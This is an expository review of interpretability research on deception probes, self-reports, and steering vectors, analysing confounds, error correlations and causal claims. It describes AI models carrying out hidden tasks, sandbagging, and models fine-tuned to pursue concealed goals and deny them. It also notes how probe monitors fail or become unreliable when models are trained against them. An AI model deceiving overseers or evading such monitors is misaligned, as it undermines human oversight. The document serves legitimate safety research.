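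von Klinski and colleagues held the prompt fixed instead. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. In the ordinary version of the test, the false answers follow the character's prompt and the true answers follow a prompt for a helpful assistant, so the prompt gives away the label. In the stricter version, both answers follow the character's prompt.

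| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after instructed lies and honest answers | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The two probes whose training prompts revealed the label fell below chance, and the two whose prompts did not reveal it hardly changed. Two other probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions or scenarios don't fit this pattern perfectly, since they fell only from 0.92 and 0.94 to 0.82. The stricter test also makes the true answer less likely and puts it at odds with the character's instructions, so the prompt may not have caused the whole drop.

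### Changes of style

Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. Probes trained on ordinary answers did much worse on these. From the smallest model to the largest, their average AUROC was 0.65, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.49.

Kumar's explanation is that the probes had learned small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers, and that the new instructions overwrote those differences. Larger models follow such instructions more faithfully, which would explain why the largest model did worst. But a classifier given only which words the answers contained scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on the ordinary data. Any difference in style therefore hardly showed in the choice of words, which fits Kumar's explanation poorly.

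Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The scores for the largest model were:

| Training data | Layer | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, original experiment | 27 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary answers, repeated at another layer | 34 | 0.921 |
| Ordinary answers and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

More varied training data raised the score by 0.062, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the rise from 0.485 to 0.983 that Kumar attributes to it. The layer also changed between those two scores, and at layer 34 the probe already scored 0.921 without the extra styles. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the original probe also did better in the repeat than in the first experiment (0.91 against 0.76 over all eight styles), and adding the four styles raised its score on the unseen ones from 0.916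 to 0.979.

### One probe for many kinds of deception

Changing the dataset caused a more lasting drop in performance. Kumar built two more sets of examples, one based on role-play and one on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says when there is no pressure. Every probe was nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on, but for the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on MASK. The 0.15 is more informative than a score near 0.5 because it means the probe consistently ranked honest answers as more deceptive. Whatever it was detecting was associated with deception in the factual questions and with honesty in MASK.

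Natarajan and colleagues tested how much choosing better instruction pairs could improve the probes. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with pairs aimed at 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment, and with pairs that varied only in wording. They then tested the probes on ten datasets, five of them from MASK. The others included fictional scenarios with an incentive to lie, deliberate underperformance on tests, and a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a false claim.

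| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on 150 separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

Scores varied widely around these averages. The standard probe scored 0.98 on the convincing game but 0.37 on MASK questions about well-known facts, where the best targeted probe scored 0.70.

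The figure of 0.797 is too high as a forecast because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores. To check how much of the gain was luck, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The same probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. They also generated a test set for each kind of deception. The probe meant to detect that kind ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe in 12. These results are fair evidence for their advice to choose a probe for a specific threat, although a probe's name doesn't reliably indicate what it detects.

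Across 2,000 probes with different settings, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training facts for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of a statement. However, the result would be much the same if the probes detected the instructions, because the instruction pair defines the labels.

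Natarajan and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the standard probe may respond when the model departs from what its role requires. In one of their examples, the model is instructed to speak for Boeing and protect its reputation, and a customer asks whether the company knew about a software fault. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Responding to departures from a role is close to the compliance confound that produced misleading readings from truth probes in the test with brackets.

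### How many independent probes a group is worth

Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialised probes but do not test it. The earlier formula for the effective number of readouts gives an idea of what averaging could achieve. Ten equally good probes with an error correlation of 0.8 are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 1.2

independent probes. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25. Two probes are worth more than that if their errors have a correlation below 0.6, so finding one probe that fails on different inputs is better than adding any number of similar ones.

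Nobody seems to have published the correlation between the errors of two deception probes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models give the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It finds substantially more agreement among models that are individually accurate, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. That measure would not work for probes that answer yes or no, because two such probes always agree when both are wrong. One would instead have to calculate the correlation between the probes' scores separately for outputs known to be honest and outputs known to be deceptive. Agreement on unlabelled outputs is not a substitute, because methods that estimate accuracy without labels need assumptions about shared errors.

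Natarajan and colleagues do report correlations between their probes' scores, which mix signal with error. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of about 0.85. Their modest accuracy makes it possible to estimate how much of this is error. Suppose that honest and deceptive responses are equally common, and that the scores within each group are normally distributed with variance 1. An AUROC of 0.70 then means that the two group averages are 0.74 apart. This difference adds 0.74²/4, or about 0.14, to the variance of each probe's scores and to the covariance between them. Removing it leaves an error correlation of

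0.85 × 1.14 − 0.14 = 0.83

At this value, the six probes provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Assuming an AUROC of 0.80 instead gives an error correlation of 0.80 and the same effective number. The estimate is rough because the published correlations pool all ten datasets. Some of the shared error may come from differences between datasets, which would matter less to someone using the probes on only one kind of conversation.

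Those six probes used the same training facts, layer and method, so their similarity is not surprising. The probes that von Klinski and colleagues collected from earlier work were much more varied. Here are six of them on the three tests in which truth and a confound point in opposite directions:

| What the probe was trained on | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
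| Instruction pairs, principal component analysis | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

All six probes fail the compliance test in the same direction, as do both truth probes trained on plain facts. Averaging them would almost certainly still favour the wrong answer, with more confidence. Among the probes from earlier work, only the one built from the answers to "Are you being deceptive?" scored well on compliance (0.96). But it scored 0.00 on persona belief and 0.20 in the ordinary version of the test with characters, so its scale often seems to be reversed.

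On the likelihood test, by contrast, the six probes range from below chance to perfect, and their average might well beat most of them. The correlation between probes' errors therefore depends on both the probes and the inputs. It could be low on ordinary conversations but higher when the model has a reason to give a compliant but false answer.

### Ensembles of layers

Some researchers already use ensembles of probes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained four types of probe on about 153,000 transcripts. Unlike instruction pairs, these transcripts are labeled by whether the model's last statement contradicts something established earlier or a well-known fact. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The transcripts include all four combinations of an honest or deceptive first answer and a yes or no reply. A probe that detected only an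 earlier lie, or only the word "yes", would do no better than chance on a balanced set of these transcripts.

All four types use the same six layers of the model:

- LinearEnsemble trains a separate linear probe on each layer and averages the six outputs. It reads one token, near the end of the final reply.
- MLPEnsemble does the same with a small neural network at each layer.
- EFC (early-fusion covariance) joins the six layers at every token of the final question and reply, then uses the averages and covariances of the result over those tokens.
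- The axial probe is a small transformer that learns how to combine tokens and layers.

The members of each ensemble therefore have the same training data, labels and method, and differ only in their layer.

In the main test, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent uses software tools to complete a task. In half the episodes, its instructions also include a hidden task that the user did not request. After each step, the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Steps count as positive from the start of the hidden task and negative before it, so a probe that detected only the hidden task's instructions would produce false alarms on the earlier steps.

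The table gives results for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, and for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Recall is the share of positive steps that a probe flags when its threshold is set so that it also flags 1% of negative steps.

| Probe | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Recall, Kimi K3 | Recall, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | 0.89 | 16% | 46% |
| MLPEnsemble | 0.94 | 31% | 39% |
| Axial | 0.98 | 61% | 30% |
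| EFC | 0.98 | 65% | 29% |

On Kimi K3, a single axial or EFC probe clearly beat both ensembles. But on the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four methods were within 0.05 of one another, and on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear ensemble had the highest recall. In BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, the axial and EFC probes again beat the ensembles on Kimi K3, scoring between 0.97 and 0.99 with each of three follow-up questions, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for the ensembles.

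The results on Kimi K3 do not prove that averaging is useless, because the ensembles differ from the other probes in two ways. They read a single token instead of the whole final exchange, and they give each layer equal weight. A probe trained on all the layers together can use one layer to subtract noise from another, as the difference x1 − x2 did in the reference model, but an equal average cannot. Measuring what averaging adds would require comparing an ensemble with its own members on the same test.

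A probe that learns its own combination can overfit to its training data. On held-out transcripts from the Nemotron-3 Ultra training set, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998, compared with an average of 0.97 for the six linear probes. But this advantage disappeared when the same model worked as an agent.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases in which the text of a conversation cannot reveal the lie. They used eight versions of one model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another. In one such comparison, with the models' written reasoning removed, an axial probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

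The probe could do this by recognising a goal from the model's fine-tuning, without detecting a lie. One of the eight versions, fine-tuned to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behave normally with free users, makes that less likely. At a threshold that gave 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of this version's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The goal was part of its fine-tuning in both cases, so recognising the goal cannot alone explain the difference. However, the system prompt identified which kind of customer was asking, so the comparison does not completely rule out that the probe was responding to the prompt.

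### Making the errors less alike

Different training data should help only if they remove different confounds. Natarajan and colleagues tried 11 alternative sets of facts, including causal claims and comparisons, and found little difference in performance. A new topic doesn't remove the link between the label and the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues did improve performance by adding examples with instructions to answer wrongly. Their probe scored 0.98 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, compared with 0.89 for the probe trained on similar facts without those examples. Some confounds are still unknown. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored only 0.17 on the test with characters.

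Probes trained on different labels can fail on different inputs. The chat-format probe trained on true and false statements scored 1.00 on the likelihood test, while the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.40. Both failed on compliance, though. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from a comparison between an agent's report and the record of its actions, and trains separate probes for false claims, evasive wording and the concealment of known problems. These labels do not depend on an instruction to deceive. But one language model judges all three kinds, so its mistakes could affect all three probes. The probes also read the activations of a second model as it processes the finished transcript, so they might detect that a report looks deceptive to a reader rather than what the agent represented when it wrote the report.

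The evidence is mixed on whether combining probes from different layers helps. Layer choice explained under 3% of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B and about 6% on Llama 3.3 70B. But this is weak evidence about shared errors, because two equally accurate probes can make mistakes on different inputs. Kumar's probes at layers 27 and 34 were both nearly perfect on ordinary answers but scored 0.49 and 0.92 on unfamiliar styles. If the layer caused that difference, two probes in the same network can have quite different weaknesses. Combining probes from neighbouring layers is less promising, since each layer adds its results to the same running total.

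The two instruction-pair probes in the table of confound tests allow a rough comparison of methods. Their training data differs by only one word in the deceptive instruction, but one probe uses logistic regression and the other uses principal component analysis. When true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, they scored 0.44 and 0.82, respectively. The probes may also read different layers, so the method may not be the only reason for this difference. On compliance they scored 0.17 and 0.07, so changing the method did not help with a confound built into the data.

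These results all concern models that nobody had trained against the probe. Training or optimising against a probe can make it unreliable.

Specialised probes can also be useful without being averaged. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever any one of them fires, which would cover more kinds of deception than a single probe. However, this rule produces more false alarms when the probes' errors are independent. If each of 16 probes gives false alarms on 1% of honest outputs and their errors are independent, at least one will fire on 15% of honest outputs, compared with 1% if their false alarms always coincide.

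## Language models' self-reports compared with probes

Researchers can also ask a model about its own state. A probe reads activations, while a self-report is an answer the model writes, so the two may make different errors. If they do, agreement between them is better evidence of a hidden variable than agreement between two probes trained the same way. But each method can create correlations of its own, for example if a model tends to give high ratings whatever the question. In the 1950s, psychologists developed a way to look for such effects.

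### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every psychological test as a combination of a trait, the hidden variable that the tester wants to measure, and a method, such as an interview or a questionnaire. A person's score depends on both. They propose measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They then check four things:

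1. Measurements of the same trait by different methods have a correlation clearly above zero.
2. This correlation is higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits are related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the tester uses.

Passing the first check is evidence of convergent validity, meaning different methods agree. The other three checks concern discriminant validity, meaning a test of one trait is not measuring another.

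Burwen and Campbell's 1957 study of attitudes shows why the whole table is necessary. In interviews, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a general attitude to authority. The study also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. The interview and checklist results correlated at 0.40 for fathers but −0.10 for bosses, and the correlations between one attitude in the interview and the other on the checklist were only 0.19 and 0.08. Much of the 0.64 therefore probably came from measuring both attitudes by interview.

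Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in most of the published data they examined, where the method usually explained more of the variation in scores than the trait did. One of the better results came from clinical psychology students who rated themselves and their teammates. Self-ratings of assertiveness correlated with teammates' ratings of it at 0.46, more strongly than assertiveness correlated with any of four other traits within either set of ratings.

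### An invented example

Suppose a researcher measures a language model's interest and distress in many conversations, using a probe and a numerical self-rating for each. The two states are unrelated, and each readout is

0.5 × trait + 0.7 × method + noise

The traits and the methods all have variance 1 and are independent of one another. The method term for the ratings could be a tendency to choose high numbers in some conversations, and for the probes it could be a response to long replies. If each readout has a total variance of 1, the trait contributes 0.25, the method 0.49 and the noise 0.26. The correlations are:

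| | Interest, probe | Distress, probe | Interest, rating | Distress, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, probe | 1 | | | |
| Distress, probe | 0.49 | 1 | | |
| Interest, rating | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | |
| Distress, rating | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1 |

The probe and the rating agree to some extent about each state, so the data pass the first two checks. They fail the third, because 0.49 is higher than 0.25. A researcher who had only the ratings might conclude that the model is distressed when it is interested.

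The two methods may also share a source of error. Suppose that all four readouts respond to emotional wording in the conversation, which adds 0.20 to every correlation and replaces part of the noise. The correlation between the probe and the rating of interest then rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Readouts that share neither trait nor method now have a correlation of 0.20, which comes entirely from the wording. Subtracting this from 0.45 recovers the trait's contribution of 0.25.

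That subtraction is correct only if interest and distress are unrelated. The table would be the same if no readout responded to wording, each trait contributed 0.45 to the variance of its readouts, and interest and distress had a correlation of 0.44. Readouts that share neither trait nor method would then have a correlation of 0.45 × 0.44, which is again 0.20, so we cannot tell from the table which account is right. The calculation also assumes that every readout depends equally on its trait and on its method. Without that assumption, there are eight unknown multipliers and only six correlations, and each trait has only two readouts, while the earlier rule for a single factor requires three.

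### Factors behind test scores

Campbell and Fiske discuss a real example of this ambiguity, a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor explained 61% of the systematic variation in scores, the form of the questions 21.5%, and the difference between mechanical and electrical content 11.5%. The general factor could be practical ability, perhaps from working in a machine shop, or it could be skill at multiple-choice tests or the effort people made. Campbell and Fiske conclude that interpreting it would require more varied methods and less closely related traits.

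Researchers now fit similar statistical models to language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats these scores as indicators of hidden capabilities. An ordinary factor model assumes that a few such capabilities explain the correlations between scores, and that anything else affecting a score is error. It does not include the language model's size. Larger language models do better on most benchmarks, so the main "capability" the factor model finds is largely a proxy for size.

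Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores, each of which includes measurement error. This model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than an ordinary factor model did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than a method that estimates capabilities from scores without allowing for measurement error. However, size is only one possible common cause. Kearns expects the faults of individual benchmarks to average out across many benchmarks, but an advantage that some models have on every multiple-choice benchmark, for example, would remain.

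### Ratings and probes in eight models

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared probes with self-ratings for four states: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). They used three LLaMA models, four Gemma models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user.

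The probes are differences of means. For each state, the researchers asked a model 20 to 24 neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, under two opposite system prompts. For example, one prompt told the model to be sad and the other told it to be happy. They then chose the layer where the probe best separated short texts written to express the two extremes, and averaged the probe's scores over that layer and its four nearest neighbours.

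They checked the probes in three ways. All 32 probes, one for each of four states in eight models, separated the short texts in the right direction, although the researchers had also used these texts to choose the layer. They then steered the models along each direction and asked another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which of two replies sounded happier, more interested and so on. It picked the intended reply in 63 to 97% of the pairs, with a median of 82%. Finally, they told the models mid-conversation to reply in the happiest or saddest way possible, and removed the instruction before reading the activations. The probes still ranked the two replies correctly on average in all 32 cases, and clearly in 31.

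After each turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, using a copy of the conversation so that the question did not affect later turns. They calculated the self-rating by averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They used this average rather than the single digit the model would write because models tend to repeat the same few digits. For example, if a model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, its self-rating is 7.4.

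They read the probes at three points: over the reply before the question, at the token after the question, just before the model gives its rating, and at the start of the next ordinary reply. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one standard deviation, after removing the average trend over the conversation. The figures are averages over the eight models.

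| State | Before the question | After the question | Next ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The probes explained about 1% of the variation in ratings within a conversation when applied before the question, and 8.4% when applied after it. From the first turn to the tenth, the average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the average scores on the corresponding probes fell.

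Martorell and Bianchi tested some simple explanations for the weak association. In case the model was rating how it felt when asked, they also asked how it had felt while writing its last reply, which raised the association by 0.05 at most. They then checked whether the earlier and later readings differed because the earlier one averages over a whole reply and the later one uses a single token. A single token from before the question gave almost the same result as the average.

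Noise in the probes probably isn't the main reason their correlation with self-reports is so weak. For wellbeing, the probe's score at the first token of a reply typically had a correlation of 0.45 with its average score over the same reply. If the two readings were equally accurate and had independent errors, a perfect rating of whatever the probe measures would have a correlation of √0.45, or 0.67, with each reading, far above the self-reports' 0.11. This estimate is rough because both readings came from the same probe and may share some errors.

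### Applying the four checks

The study measures several traits with two methods, so Campbell and Fiske's checks apply. The ratings barely pass the first check before the question and do somewhat better after it, at least for wellbeing and interest.

For the second check, Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes, read after the question. The rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in 9 of 32 cases, when chance would give 8. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the focus rating's association was 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. A more sensitive comparison, which used the strength of the associations and not just their rank, showed a slightly stronger association with the matching probe.

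The other two checks require the correlations between states within each method:

| Pair of states | Ratings | Probes before the question | Probes after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing and interest | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Wellbeing and focus | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Interest and focus | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Wellbeing and impulsivity | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Interest and impulsivity | 0.11 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
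| Focus and impulsivity | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

Ratings of interest and focus correlate much more strongly with each other (0.44) than either does with its own probe, so they fail the third check. The ratings also fail the fourth check, because the probe readout for impulsiveness falls as the one for interest rises, while the ratings of these two states rise together slightly.

The ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus therefore seem to share something that the probes detect much less or not at all. It could be a tendency to give high numbers, or an impression of how well the conversation is going. Another test, in which the models also rated the same states in the user, gives some support to the second possibility. For wellbeing, the self-rating had an association of 0.27 with the rating of the user and 0.39 with a third-person rating of "the assistant". For focus, the self-rating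 was more strongly associated with the rating of the user than with that of "the assistant".

### Larger models and an earlier result

Larger models' ratings did not match the probes' earlier readings any better. Each doubling of model size changed the association between the ratings and the readings taken before the question by 0.01 in the LLaMA models and by almost nothing in the Gemma models. As size increased, the ratings became less correlated with one another, and self-ratings became easier to distinguish from ratings of the user, but the ratings did not become more closely associated with the matching probes than with the others. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and much larger models might behave differently.

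An earlier version of the paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using 40 conversations, it reported correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model's ratings and probe scores taken before the question. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest. The later version reports associations of 0.07 and 0.11 for the same states in that model.

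Part of the difference may be statistical, because the earlier correlations pooled all turns and conversations, and anything that differed between conversations could raise them. But pooling can't easily explain the whole difference, because the earlier version also found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 in the first turn of the 3-billion-parameter model's conversations, where there is no trend to remove. In the later version, the first-turn correlation averaged only 0.13 over all models and states. The conversations and some details of the probes changed between versions, so the size of the association may depend heavily on such choices. The later results deserve more weight because they cover more models and many more conversations.

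### What the probes may be reading

A low correlation between probe and rating does not show which is wrong. The probes' training prompts mostly describe a way of writing. For example, the sadness prompt specifies "subdued, heavy, reflective wording", and the boredom prompt specifies minimal replies. The checks with the judge and the instructions also concern how a reply sounds. The probes may therefore measure the emotion expressed in the text rather than a state that exists independently of it. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion probes track the emotions of any character in a text, not just those of the model. If these probes do the same, a model could rate its own state correctly and its ratings could still differ from the probe readouts.

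The same possibility affects the paper's result that asking a question changes the state. After the model was asked for a rating, the interest probe's reading fell by an average of 5.3 standard deviations and the wellbeing probe's by 2.8, while the impulsivity probe's rose by 3.0. Martorell and Bianchi interpret this as the question displacing the state. But questions about the length or formality of the conversation had a similar effect. All the questions called for a number, and the interest probe had learned to distinguish detailed replies from minimal ones, so it might give a low score whenever the model is about to write a single digit, whether or not anything like interest has changed. Under either explanation, a probe reading taken after the question does not reliably indicate the state before it.

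The closer agreement after the question is weak evidence because the network is already calculating which digit to write at that token, so the probe may partly be reading the rating itself. Martorell and Bianchi found that the probe's score after a question about length hardly predicted the wellbeing rating (0.07, compared with 0.33 after the wellbeing question). They take this to mean the rating depends on the state its own question produces. We would expect the same result if the probe were reading the coming digit, because the question about length has a different answer. Steering the model along the probe's direction usually moved the rating as expected, but this also fits both explanations if the direction partly encodes the digit.

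Reversing the scale would help show whether a probe reads interest or the number the model is about to give. If 0 meant very interested and 9 meant very bored, a probe that reads interest should correlate negatively with the number, while one that reads the upcoming number should still correlate positively.

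## Whether interventions single out one explanation

Reversing a rating scale is an intervention because the researcher deliberately changes something and observes what follows. Researchers often intervene when someone objects that a probe may only detect a correlation. If changing an activation changes what the model does, the activation must have some influence on the model's behavior. But many explanations of how the model works can still be consistent with that result.

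### Changing one variable at a time

Suppose the activation along some direction, A, predicts how strongly a language model refuses a request, B. Earlier layers also represent how violent the request sounds, C, which the researcher has not measured. On one account, C affects A, and A affects refusal:

A = C + noise

B = 0.8A + noise

On the other account, C affects both, and A has no influence on refusal:

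A = C + noise

B = C + noise

Let every variable be normally distributed with mean zero. C has variance 1 and the noise in A has variance 0.25. The noise in B has variance 0.45 on the first account and 0.25 on the second. On both accounts, A and B then have variance 1.25 and covariance 1, so the accounts are observationally equivalent for anyone who sees only A and B. The table shows the average of B in three situations:

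| Account | A happens to be 2 | An edit sets A to 2 | An edit sets A to 2 and C to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A affects refusal | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C affects both | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

Setting A to 2 regardless of the request breaks the link between A and C, so it distinguishes the two accounts. If the edit also changes C, the two accounts can again lead to the same prediction.

Changing only one variable in a network is hard. Editing a layer can't change the layers before it, but the added vector may overlap with the direction that carries C to the output. Rewording the request to raise A is usually worse, since the new wording may also sound more violent. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, steering with a single autoencoder feature usually changed several concepts at once.

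### What a claim has to specify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting evidence into three levels, and argue that researchers often draw conclusions that require a higher level of evidence than they have. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

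| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The edit affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
| On one jailbroken prompt, a certain edit would have led to refusal | The edit works in this case | The edit works on other prompts |

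The third level is easier to reach with networks than with people, because a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the edit, while a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. Comparing the two runs doesn't help with edits that nobody has tried.

Joshi and colleagues propose that every claim about a model's internals should specify the quantity it concerns, the interventions that would determine that quantity, and the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart (the equivalence class). The claim "This is the honesty feature" specifies none of these, while "Adding this vector at layer 16 raises the share of honest answers to these questions by ten points" specifies the quantity and the intervention. One can then ask which other vectors would have the same effect.

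The rule also helps a researcher decide what data to collect, such as texts in which the sentiment changes but the topic stays the same. Joshi and colleagues compare this to choosing how to examine two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal which one it is, but looking at or weighing them won't.

### Different steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, work out an equivalence class for steering. Steering adds a multiple α of a vector v to the activation at one layer. The model's immediate output is a list of logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. For small edits, the logits change by approximately

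α J v

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each number in the activation rises slightly. Some directions v₀ may have no effect on the logits, so that J v₀ = 0. Together they form the null space of J. Adding one of them to the steering vector makes no difference:

J(v + v₀) = J v + J v₀ = J v

If the null space contains any direction, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and no experiment on the model's outputs can distinguish them within the range where the approximation holds.

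Suppose, for example, that an activation has three numbers and the later layers use only the first two. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then have the same effect, even though they point 66 degrees apart. Every vector with that effect must begin with 2 and 1, so the part that affects the output is determined and only the unused part is arbitrary. A researcher who wants a unique answer can report the shortest vector with that effect, here (2, 1, 0), which has no unused part.

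A probe that reads the unused third number would still respond to one of these vectors and not the other. Because steering vectors can differ in a part that is unused, the angle between two of them, like the angle between two probes, is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing.

The size of the null space in real models is unclear. A typical activation has about 4,000 numbers and a typical vocabulary about 50,000 tokens, so in principle every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect a large null space because outputs vary in far fewer ways than the vocabulary size suggests. In the April 2026 version of the paper, they estimate its size from how activations vary, not from the Jacobian. But adding a vector along a direction in which activations rarely vary could still have a strong effect.

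The null space can also change with the prompt. If a different prompt makes the later layers use the third number, the two vectors in the example have different effects on that prompt. Only directions that have no effect on any prompt remain ambiguous. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that more prompts won't help if they all share a null space, but they don't show that real prompts share one.

An earlier version of the paper claimed more broadly that steering vectors are ambiguous even without the linear approximation. One could describe the activations in different coordinates, adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, and get a different steering vector with the same effect. This requires changing the weights, so it has no practical relevance for a model whose weights are fixed, as the earlier version acknowledges. The April version proves the ambiguity only for the linear approximation.

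### The test with random vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built each steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a formal and an informal message on the same topic, by taking the difference in mean activations at a middle layer. They then added a random vector at right angles to it, generated text with the original and the altered vector, and scored each text for the trait based on marker words and features of style.

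Cohen's d measures the gap between the two sets of scores by dividing the difference in their averages by the standard deviation. Values below 0.2 count as negligible by convention.

| Version of the paper | Traits | Average d, Qwen | Average d, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| April 2026 | 5 | 0.131 | 0.119 |

The differences are slightly larger in the later version but still negligible. But the experiment does not test the theorem, because a random vector is not in the null space. The earlier version estimates that only 20 to 25% of such a vector's squared length lies there. The April version also reports that the added component changes the logits 54 to 105% as much as steering does, so the later layers clearly respond to it even though the trait score hardly changes.

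The experiment therefore supports the weaker conclusion that one score for politeness or humour does not determine the steering vector. Anyone who also compared the logits could tell the two vectors apart.

The scores may also be unreliable. In the earlier version, the random vector alone had 96 to 101% of the steering vector's measured effect. The scores probably barely respond to steering, which would make any two vectors seem equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath take the result as evidence that the vectors are equivalent, but if that were right, almost any direction would make a model's writing more formal, more polite and funnier. In the same version, they also predicted a high correlation between the scores under the original and altered vectors, but found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.41 with the larger set of random vectors. Randomness in the generated text could partly explain the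 low correlations.

The paper lists assumptions that could make a steering vector identifiable, such as that traits vary independently and are not normally distributed, or that the vector has only a few non-zero entries. The earlier version leaves testing them to future work.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Researchers can list every possible explanation of a very small network, but not of a language model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on tasks such as XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each. An explanation is an algorithm made of logic gates, together with where in the network each step happens. Even for XOR, a network could use more than one algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both" or "the first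 without the second, or the second without the first".

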